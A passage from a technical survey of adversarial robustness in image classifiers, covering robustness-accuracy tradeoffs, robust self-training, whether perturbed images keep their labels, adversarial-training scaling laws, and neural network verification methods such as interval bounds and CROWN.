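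The first two properties are easy to check. A classifier with access to the table can round the first 22 coordinates and look up the answer, which works against any perturbation smaller than 1. For clean accuracy alone, a learner can use the sign of the last coordinate, which requires no data.

For the third property, suppose the adversary always sets the last coordinate to zero. The learner must then rely on the table, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of it. Averaged over all possible tables, the learner predicts the labels of unseen combinations correctly half the time, whatever the training data contain. Its average accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, counting the 1.2% it has seen and half of the rest. For general $n$, the construction uses $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 7$ coordinates, so that the examples cover at most 1/64 of the table.

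The same construction shows how the first claim can lead to the second. If the adversary can move the last coordinate by $2\delta$, it can turn either of that coordinate's values into the other. On an unseen combination, the learner can then either follow the last coordinate, which is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack, or ignore it and guess, which is right half the time in both cases. Guessing raises robust accuracy by about 49 points and lowers clean accuracy by as much. A learner with the whole table would not need to guess, so it would not face this tradeoff.

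Nakkiran, and Li and colleagues, used similar constructions to show that a robust classifier may need a great deal of computation or a huge network. Prach and Lampert instead consider how many training examples it needs, but the same reservation applies. The table's entries are arbitrary, so seeing one doesn't help predict the next, whereas seeing one photograph of a cat does help in recognising another.

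They also prove that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension $d$ is always enough under ℓ∞. If some classifier is robust at radius $\delta$ on inputs in the unit cube, the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius $\delta/2$ with $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples. For CIFAR-10 with $\delta = 8/255$, that is more than $10^{4600}$ examples. Real images are less spread out than this bound assumes. Prach and Lampert use the distances between CIFAR-10 images to estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28, but even at that dimension, it would take about $10^{31}$ images for the nearest neighbour to typically lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1.

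### Training-set size and low-variance directions

To see whether anything similar happens with photographs, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Their robust networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a large enough lead for the correct class proves that no nearby input gets a different label. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets, so that all the networks were trained with the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) by about 5 points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

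Limited capacity doesn't explain the low test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network without the usual random crops and flips, it reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. They point out that this shows the network has enough capacity to fit 50,000 images, but doesn't show that it has enough for every image the classes could produce.

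Prach and Lampert next looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart of the tiny last coordinate. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components and trained both an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz one on what was left.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified training accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
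|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy from them alone. They are useless for certified robustness because a small perturbation can overwrite them. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, give 39% clean accuracy. The fourth row comes closest to the theorem because it combines large features that generalise poorly with small ones that an adversary can erase, and ordinary training does well there while robust training doesn't.

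However, the table doesn't explain the whole loss. Without the small components, the ordinary network still reaches 91% and the 1-Lipschitz network 61%, close to their results on the full images. Most of the difficulty is therefore in learning robustly from the first 512 components, though some of these also have little variance.

Another of their experiments also shows the loss of clean accuracy. One architecture reached 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy with one setting of the loss function, and 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. So the architecture can generalise well on clean images, but no setting they tried gave good results on both measures.

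### Correct labels that raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adding correctly labelled perturbed images to a limited training set can raise clean error, even when a perfect predictor exists and the model can represent it. The reason is not obvious, since correctly labelled images ought to provide extra information.

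The example is linear regression without noise, where the label is a weighted sum of three coordinates. The true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$. The training set is the single input $(0, 0, 1)$ with label 1, which determines the third weight but leaves the first two undetermined. Many weight vectors fit, and the method returns the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which sets the first two weights to zero.

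Clean error is the average squared error on new inputs. Let the coordinates be uncorrelated with mean zero, and let the first two have variances 1 and 10. With the third weight correct,

$$\text{clean error} = 1\cdot(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 10\cdot\theta_2^2,$$

which is 1 for the weights $(0, 0)$.

Adding the input $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct label is also 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1. The shortest vector that satisfies this is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which improves the first weight but worsens the second. Because new inputs vary ten times as much in the second coordinate, the clean error rises to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$.

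The added point can be close to the original. The input $(0.01, 0.01, 0.99)$ also has label 1 and leads to the same weights. The new predictor has higher clean error, but like the true predictor, it gives the same output for every input along this line.

The preference for small weights causes the damage because it treats the two unknown directions alike, while mistakes in the second count ten times as much towards clean error. If both variances were 1, adding the point would reduce the error from 1 to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correctly labelled points never raises clean error in this setting if all directions have equal variance, or if the training and added points together span the whole space. In the second case, only the true weights fit the data, so enough data will remove the problem.

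They also illustrate it with a curve fitted to a staircase. With only a few points, the smoothest fit is a straight line that follows the overall slope well. If the curve must also be flat close to each training point, as the steps are, the smoothest curve that meets this condition can miss the overall slope and have large errors where data are sparse. Training a neural network doesn't explicitly minimise the length of its weight vector, so the example shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in image classifiers.

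### Robust self-training

The diagnosis suggests choosing among the robust predictors by how they behave on typical inputs instead of by the size of their weights. Robust self-training, which several groups had proposed in 2019 to improve robustness, does this with unlabelled data. An ordinary network trains on the labelled images, then predicts labels for a large unlabelled collection. A second network trains on both sets, with losses for clean and perturbed versions of each image.

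In the regression example, the second stage considers only weights that fit the labelled point and its perturbations, and picks those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. It does this by minimising $\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2$ with $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$.

| Method | First two weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Fit with the perturbed point | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 |
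| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.09 |
| True weights | (1, 0) | 0 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, a predictor trained by robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary predictor that supplied the guessed labels, and that its robust error equals its own clean error. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the true label.

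The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images from a web collection and WideResNet-28-10 networks trained at the usual radius of 8/255. The attack was projected gradient descent.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
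| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Consistency penalty without guessed labels | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training had higher clean and robust accuracy than either supervised method. The guessed labels matter, since a method that used the same unlabelled images only to penalise changes in the prediction had lower clean accuracy than TRADES. But the loss of clean accuracy didn't disappear as it does in the theorem. The better of the two robust networks on clean images was still 4.6 points less accurate on them than the ordinary network that also had the extra images.

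At a radius of 2/255, robust self-training reached a higher clean accuracy than ordinary training (95.15% against 94.63%) with a smaller network. The ordinary network was trained without unlabelled images, so the extra data may explain the difference.

These results are now well behind the best. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which was trained with synthetic images, beats the best robust self-training results by about 2 points of clean accuracy and by more than 10 points of robust accuracy under a stronger attack. It still has lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks. It is also much larger than the networks of 2020, so its lead isn't due to data alone.

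Synthetic images have raised certified accuracy too. Prach and Lampert cite a 1-Lipschitz network that reaches 78.1% at radius 36/255 with a million generated images, while their own network reached 62% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The two networks also differ in design, and a model trained on 940 million images helped filter the generated ones. When Prach and Lampert added synthetic images without enlarging their own networks, the gains eventually shrank.

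### Clean accuracy as the training set grows

If limited data cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 sets ranging from 1,250 images to the full 50,000, and found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the sets grew. They suggest that the gap could vanish with infinite data.

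Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images and reduced it only with more. They see adversarial training as a form of data augmentation, which helps when there are too few images to learn a good ordinary classifier but lowers clean accuracy when there are more.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. The benefit of adversarial training with few images was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10, the only image dataset in the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues. They also trained differently, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight and using radii of only 1/255 and 2/255, because their small network couldn't fit perturbed images at larger radii. The results are similar when the set-ups match. On all of CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with equal weights, adversarial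 training lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points in their experiment and 2.1 in that of Tsipras and colleagues. At 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured a loss of 7.5 points with equal weights and 12.6 with perturbed images only. A gap that narrows with more data at 2/255 is therefore weak evidence of what unlimited data would do at the usual radius of 8/255.

The two trends could also be parts of one curve. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies two equal Gaussian classes with a linear loss. This loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises, so the paper caps the size of each weight. Suppose a single feature has mean $\pm 1$ and standard deviation 2, and $u$ is the training-set average of the feature multiplied by its label. Ordinary training gives the feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of $u$. Adversarial training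 does the same if $|u| > \varepsilon$. Otherwise the adversary can cancel the feature, and the best weight is zero.

With little data, $u$ varies so widely that the ordinary weight often has the wrong sign, so dropping the feature raises clean loss only slightly on average. With more data, $u$ settles near 1. If $\varepsilon = 0.9$, $u$ is then often just below $\varepsilon$, and adversarial training discards a feature that ordinary training uses correctly. With still more data, $u$ almost always exceeds 0.9, and both methods give the feature the same weight. If the weight's limit is 1, the gap in clean loss is 0.03 with one example, 0.39 with 25, 0.16 with 400 and below 0.01 with 2,500. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than 1, adversarial training eventually always discards the feature, and the gap keeps growing as data is added.

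These figures differ from the paper's by a factor of two because its formula seems to contain a slip. When $|u| < \varepsilon$, the formula reverses the sign of the weight instead of setting it to zero. The reversed weight can't be the minimiser, because its adversarial loss is positive and a weight of zero has a loss of zero. Correcting the formula halves the gap at every sample size but keeps the shape of the curve that Chen and colleagues describe.

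The slip matters more in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), which uses the same formula to study the robust classifier's clean loss itself. The paper derives a "medium" range of radii, just below the mean, in which more data first lowers the loss, then raises it, then lowers it again. With the corrected weight, more data steadily lowers the loss at every radius below the mean and raises it only at radii above the mean. The paper's simulation of the linear loss shows a rise at radii below the mean, so it rests on the same formula, but the simulations with other losses don't use it. In one of these, which counted classification errors directly and set the mean and standard deviation both to 1, the clean error still rose and then fell as data were added at radii between 0.7 and 1.

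Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found the same pattern as Tsipras and colleagues in regression with noisy labels. Adversarial training lowers clean error when there are fewer examples than parameters and raises it when there are many more examples than parameters. An ℓ2 adversary can change a linear prediction by up to $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector, so adversarial training favours short weight vectors. This limits overfitting when data are scarce, but when data are plentiful it only pulls the weights away from their true values.

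Adversarial training on scarce data thus helps in the model of Javanmard and colleagues but hurts in the example of Raghunathan and colleagues, although both are linear regression. This difference is consistent with Raghunathan and colleagues' condition on variances. Javanmard and colleagues assume that inputs vary equally in all directions, so the preference for small weights suits the data. In the example of Raghunathan and colleagues, however, one direction has ten times the variance of another.

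The models also give different results with unlimited data, for a different reason. Javanmard and colleagues let the adversary move an input in any direction, including directions that change its true value, but still score the prediction against the original label. The predictor with the lowest robust error then has a shorter weight vector than the true one, and the loss of clean accuracy remains however much data there is. Raghunathan and colleagues allow only perturbations that keep the true label, and in their model enough data removes the loss entirely.

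## Does every input in the norm ball keep its original label?

Benchmarks assume that every input in the ball keeps the label of the original, but on CIFAR-10 this is sometimes false. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network at 8/255 and judged that about 7% of the test images no longer fitted their labels. Most of the network's errors, however, were on images that still fitted their labels.

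### Why no single radius suits every input

For an input $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. If the norm ball around $x$ has a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it contains inputs of another class. Reducing the radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ avoids this but also excludes larger perturbations that are harmless. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. The problem is worse for small objects because a small perturbation can cover them.

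*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example under ℓ∞. A photograph of a rose hip still shows a rose hip after noise, blur or a saturation change with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255, but another change with the same norm makes it show something else.

Suppose $x$ shows a cat and $x'$, within $\varepsilon$ of it, shows a dog. A classifier that labels $x'$ "dog" makes a robust error on $x$, while one that labels it "cat" misclassifies $x'$. No training method can remove this conflict, because it follows from the definition of robust error. It lowers clean accuracy only if images like $x'$ also occur as unperturbed inputs. Such images seem to be rare in CIFAR-10, since the closest test and training photographs with different labels are 0.220 apart under ℓ∞. Any image that is within 8/255 of a test photograph but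 belongs to a different class is therefore at least 0.18 from every training photograph of that class.

### Digits that change class while the prediction stays the same

Tramèr and colleagues call $x'$ an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label differs from that of $x$ but the classifier's answer doesn't. To make such examples from 100 MNIST test digits, their algorithm slightly rotated and shifted the training digits of other classes and picked the result closest to each test digit. The ℓ∞ version used the full perturbation allowed, 0.3 or 0.4, to move the test digit towards that image. Another version limited the number of changed pixels, often called the ℓ0 norm. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and tried applying only some of the clusters. Its successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered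 50 digits by hand.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. For the images with new labels, the last three columns give the share on which each classifier agreed with people. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed to be robust on MNIST.

| Change allowed | Images that people gave a new label | Ordinary network | Network adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
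|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% (26% by hand) | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% (88% by hand) | 51% | 16% | 8% |

These percentages come from few images, but the ordinary network agreed with people more often than any of the robust classifiers did. By the usual measure, Binary-ABS is 60% accurate under attack at a radius of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images the algorithm altered, the network's label matched the original label 96% of the time and matched the label people gave 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, because the network's label does stay the same throughout the ball, but that label is wrong for many of these images.

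A simple model explains how a network can score so well and still make this mistake. The sign of one feature, $x_1 = \pm\tfrac12$, defines the true label. A second feature, $x_2 = \pm 1$, is almost unrelated to the label in general, but it matches the label 99% of the time in the tidied dataset used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is 99% accurate even at a radius of 0.99, although changing $x_1$ by just over 0.5 alters the true label. MNIST has features like $x_2$. The number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well there, even under perturbations of 0.4, but presumably predicts handwritten 8s poorly elsewhere. Label changes within the ball therefore need not lower clean or robust accuracy as benchmarks measure them.

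Training against larger perturbations made networks agree with people less often on the altered digits. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits helped, but networks trained this way at large radii still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is about thirteen times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 evidence that Tramèr and colleagues cite is also for larger radii, such as 25/255, at which changes can reliably fool human labellers. Suggala and colleagues had left open whether labels also change at commonly used radii.

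### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues approached the question indirectly, by asking why accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 71% and whether larger networks and more data would raise it. They used TRADES to train eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic images. Three image generators, one of them run at five settings, produced seven grades of image quality, and the training sets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images. The team measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The generated images had FIDs from 35.5 to 1.65.

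With $N$ parameters, $D$ training images and an FID of $F$, their main fitted formula for the test loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The loss in the formula is the TRADES objective. The first term shrinks slowly as the network grows, and the second shrinks slowly as the training set grows. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large. The third term remains no matter how large the network and training set become. The formula also predicted the losses well for two grades of synthetic data that the team had not used to fit it.

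By this formula, earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they had. Using as much training computation as the previous record holder, the team trained a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and gained about one percentage point of accuracy under AutoAttack. Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including repeats. It currently leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71% accuracy under attack.

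The team converted loss $L$ to accuracy under attack with a fitted straight line, accuracy $\approx 1.26 - 0.75L$. With perfect synthetic images and unlimited size, the loss falls to 0.48 and the accuracy levels off at about 90%. With the best images the team had, the loss falls only to 0.56, which gives a limit of about 84%. A second formula, which treats data quality differently, has a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. The plateau is therefore uncertain by at least a few points, and all these figures extrapolate far beyond the networks in the experiment.

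Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy of about 90% would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024, and hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network. The network would have trillions of parameters, according to their fitted formula. The estimate assumes the same training method and type of network, so a more efficient method could lower it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports diminishing returns, with robustness levelling off logarithmically across vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

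### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the images themselves caused the plateau, using the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled every attacked version and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones.

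The other 7,371 attacked images had not fooled the network, and the team assumed that people would label them correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which is why the team found that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. That 10% somewhat overstates the effect of the attack, because the same people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of the 2,629 images.

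The team also made a stricter count, calling an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. The attack therefore turned fewer than 3% of the test images into recognisable members of another class. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's attacked accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The remaining 1,902 errors are on images whose labels still fit, so label changes explain at most about a quarter of the network's failures under attack.

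The match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau doesn't imply that perfect robustness is impossible, though Bartoldson and colleagues take it as a sign that it is. The benchmark scores answers against the original label, and the MNIST networks kept that label on digits that people read differently. If an attacked photograph of a horse looks like a dog, a network that answers "dog", as people would, is scored as wrong, but another network could still answer "horse". The match may also be a coincidence, because AutoAttack would produce different images against a more robust network.

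### How far the result generalises

Three labellers from the research team are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The images are also unusual, because how an attack changes an image depends on the network used. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) shows this dependence in a larger experiment with online participants, who saw each ImageNet photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine classes. Perturbations designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people. Perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 30, designed with an adversarially trained network, made people choose a different class about 90% of the time. Those aimed at a particular class made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

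A length of 30 is ten times the radius used to train that network. It is also about five times the distance to the farthest corner of the customary ℓ∞ ball for ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show that labels change within that ball. The experiment does suggest that an attack on a less robust CIFAR-10 network would produce fewer invalid images than the attack on the record holder. But AutoAttack searches only for images that the network misclassifies. A search for images that people would label differently might find them around many more photographs, so 7% is not an upper limit.

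Later evidence at 8/255 is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a defence that combines predictions made at several resolutions. The successful perturbations "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways, and a lecture audience given a short list of classes agreed with the attacker's chosen label. A perturbation at this radius can be quite visible without changing the class. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image in a study where 330 people tried to spot altered photographs of birds.

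### Proposals to redefine robust error

Suggala and colleagues' amended definition ignores perturbations that change the reference classifier's label. They also showed that, under the benchmark definition, clean and robust accuracy don't conflict if some Bayes classifier's prediction stays constant within $\varepsilon$ of almost every input. Otherwise, putting enough weight on robustness lowers clean accuracy.

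In one example, the inputs fill two squares, one with first coordinates from −3 to −1 and the other from 1 to 3. Labels are positive for 70% of inputs in the right-hand square and 30% in the left-hand square. A classifier with its boundary where the first coordinate is zero has a clean error of 30%, the lowest possible, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 changes its prediction on any input. Clean and robust accuracy don't conflict here, even though the labels are very uncertain, because the more likely label changes only in the empty gap between the squares. In a simulation with linear classifiers, the clean error rose above 30% only at perturbation radii beyond 1.

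Adversarial training can still be necessary under the amended definition. If some coordinates are always zero in the data, they have no effect on clean error, and gradient descent leaves their random starting weights unchanged. An adversary can then use those coordinates to reverse the prediction without changing the true label. Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary training can therefore leave a linear classifier with a robust error of at least 95%.

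Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change the training target instead. Write $p(x)$ for the true probabilities of the classes at $x$ and $p_\theta(x)$ for the network's. In effect, adversarial training minimises the first of these quantities, and Pang and colleagues propose the second, which they call SCORE:

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathcal{D}\big(p(x),\, p_\theta(x')\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathcal{D}\big(p(x'),\, p_\theta(x')\big).$$

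Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $x'$ ranges over the ball around $x$. Suppose a photograph has a 95% chance of showing a cat and a blurrier one nearby has a 70% chance. The first target pushes the network towards 95% for both photographs, while the second pushes it towards 95% for the sharper one and 70% for the blurrier one. The true probabilities minimise SCORE exactly, so with unlimited data the most robust network by this measure is also the most accurate.

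Nobody knows $p(x')$ for photographs, so Pang and colleagues minimise a bound. If $\mathcal{D}$ obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE differs from the usual objective by at most a constant $C$, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. So lowering the usual objective helps at first, but pushing it below $C$ makes the network's predictions smoother than the true probabilities. They therefore replaced the usual loss with squared error, which is the square of a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. For ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, squared error with a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%.

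SCORE does not solve the problem of changed labels. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the ball, so they evaluate their networks in the usual way. They also expect some trade-off to remain when training data are limited.

A third proposal lets the allowed change vary by input and direction. Muthukumar and colleagues call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They measure how far a perturbation moves the input in each unsafe direction, divide by the distance at which the label changes, and take the largest ratio. Suppose there is only one unsafe direction and the label changes after 2 units. A perturbation that goes straight to that boundary scores 1. One that moves 1 unit in the unsafe direction and 5 units at right angles to it scores only 0.5, although it is more than twice as long. They estimate the unsafe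 directions from training images of other classes, and they adapted AutoAttack to the resulting perturbation sets. The estimate can miss some unsafe directions, because a change that makes people see a dog need not point towards any dog image in the training set.

A simpler remedy is to choose a radius for each dataset. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most images but 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to avoid changing their true labels.

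The main objection to redefining robust error is that it requires a labelling rule nobody has. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a suitable distance is as hard as classification. If a distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input perfectly, by choosing the nearest example. Likewise, a program that could supply the reference label at every point of a ball would already be the classifier that researchers are trying to build.

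People can label individual attacked images, but they can't check every point in a ball. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the benchmark. But different images become invalid depending on the network under attack, so each new network would need its own human study. Robust networks can't yet replace human labellers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 leading robust ImageNet networks with human judgments of 1,008 images. All 17 agreed with people more often than chance, but significantly less often than 86%, the lower estimate of the highest agreement possible given the variation among people.

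Testing robustness on a fixed norm ball requires only the original labels. The ball is the same for every network, so researchers can compare their results, and its simple shape makes it possible to prove claims about every point in it. However, a perfect score at a radius of 8/255 would require a network to keep the original label on some perturbed images that people would label differently.

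## How can the robust accuracy of a trained network be proved?

To prove that a network labels an image correctly throughout the ball, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the ball, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The proof succeeds if this bound is positive.

Let $\hat x$ be an input with true label $y$, and let $f_j(x)$ be the score the network gives to class $j$. The verifier has to show that

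$$\min_{\|x-\hat x\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f_y(x)-f_j(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{for every } j\ne y.$$

On CIFAR-10, that means nine minimisation problems per image, one for each incorrect class. An attack finds points where the margin is low, which gives an upper bound on the minimum margin. A verifier computes a lower bound, and the image is proved robust if that bound is above zero for all nine classes.

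A tiny network makes the methods easy to compare. Its input is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, and its margin is

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

At any $x$, one of the two ReLU units outputs zero and the other outputs $|x|$. The margin is therefore $1.5-|x|$, and its smallest value is 0.5, which it reaches at either end of the range.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Every ReLU unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to minimise. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns, and no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

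The reason is that the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also solve 3-SAT, a standard problem for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode such formulas, with one input between 0 and 1 per variable and a single hidden layer. The following weights do the job:

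- For the clause "a or b or not c", one unit computes $\text{ReLU}(1-a-b-(1-c))$. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
- For each variable $a$, two units compute $\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(2a-1)$. This equals $a$ up to ½ and $1-a$ beyond it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the margin is positive over the whole cube exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula. The cube is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½, so checking that the margin is positive over it is an ordinary verification problem.

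NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 of these networks, with up to 100 variables and time limits averaging about 100 seconds. Four of the 13 competing programs solved all 100.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of any method, about as much as running the network twice. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero.

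In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie between 0 and 1, so interval bounds only show that the margin is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. The proof fails, although the network is robust. The margin could be −0.5 only if both units output 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval bounds can't rule this out because they give each unit's range separately, without tracking which input produces which value. The resulting error usually grows from layer to layer, so interval bounds are most useful on networks whose training kept the intervals narrow.

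### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the link to the input. Suppose that a unit's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad\text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range of $z$. If that range doesn't include zero, the unit is linear over it and needs no approximation.

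In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $(1-x)/2$ for $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Their slopes cancel, so they add up to 1 at every $x$. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and this bound is exact.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, works backward from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the unit has a negative weight in that function and with its lower line if the weight is positive. This gives a linear lower bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeating the step gives a bound $g^\top x+h$ in terms of the input. The minimum of this bound over the ball is $g^\top\hat x+h-\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ under ℓ∞ or $g^\top\hat x+h-\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ under ℓ2. CROWN needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every unit to construct the lines, and it can compute them by the same procedure, one layer at a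 time.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible. For example, the function $\text{ReLU}(x)-x/2$ has a minimum of 0 on $[-1,1]$. A lower line with slope 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.5, while a slope of ½ gives the exact minimum.

Linear bounds still treat each unit separately, which limits them however well one chooses the lines. Consider two inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

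$$2.5-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

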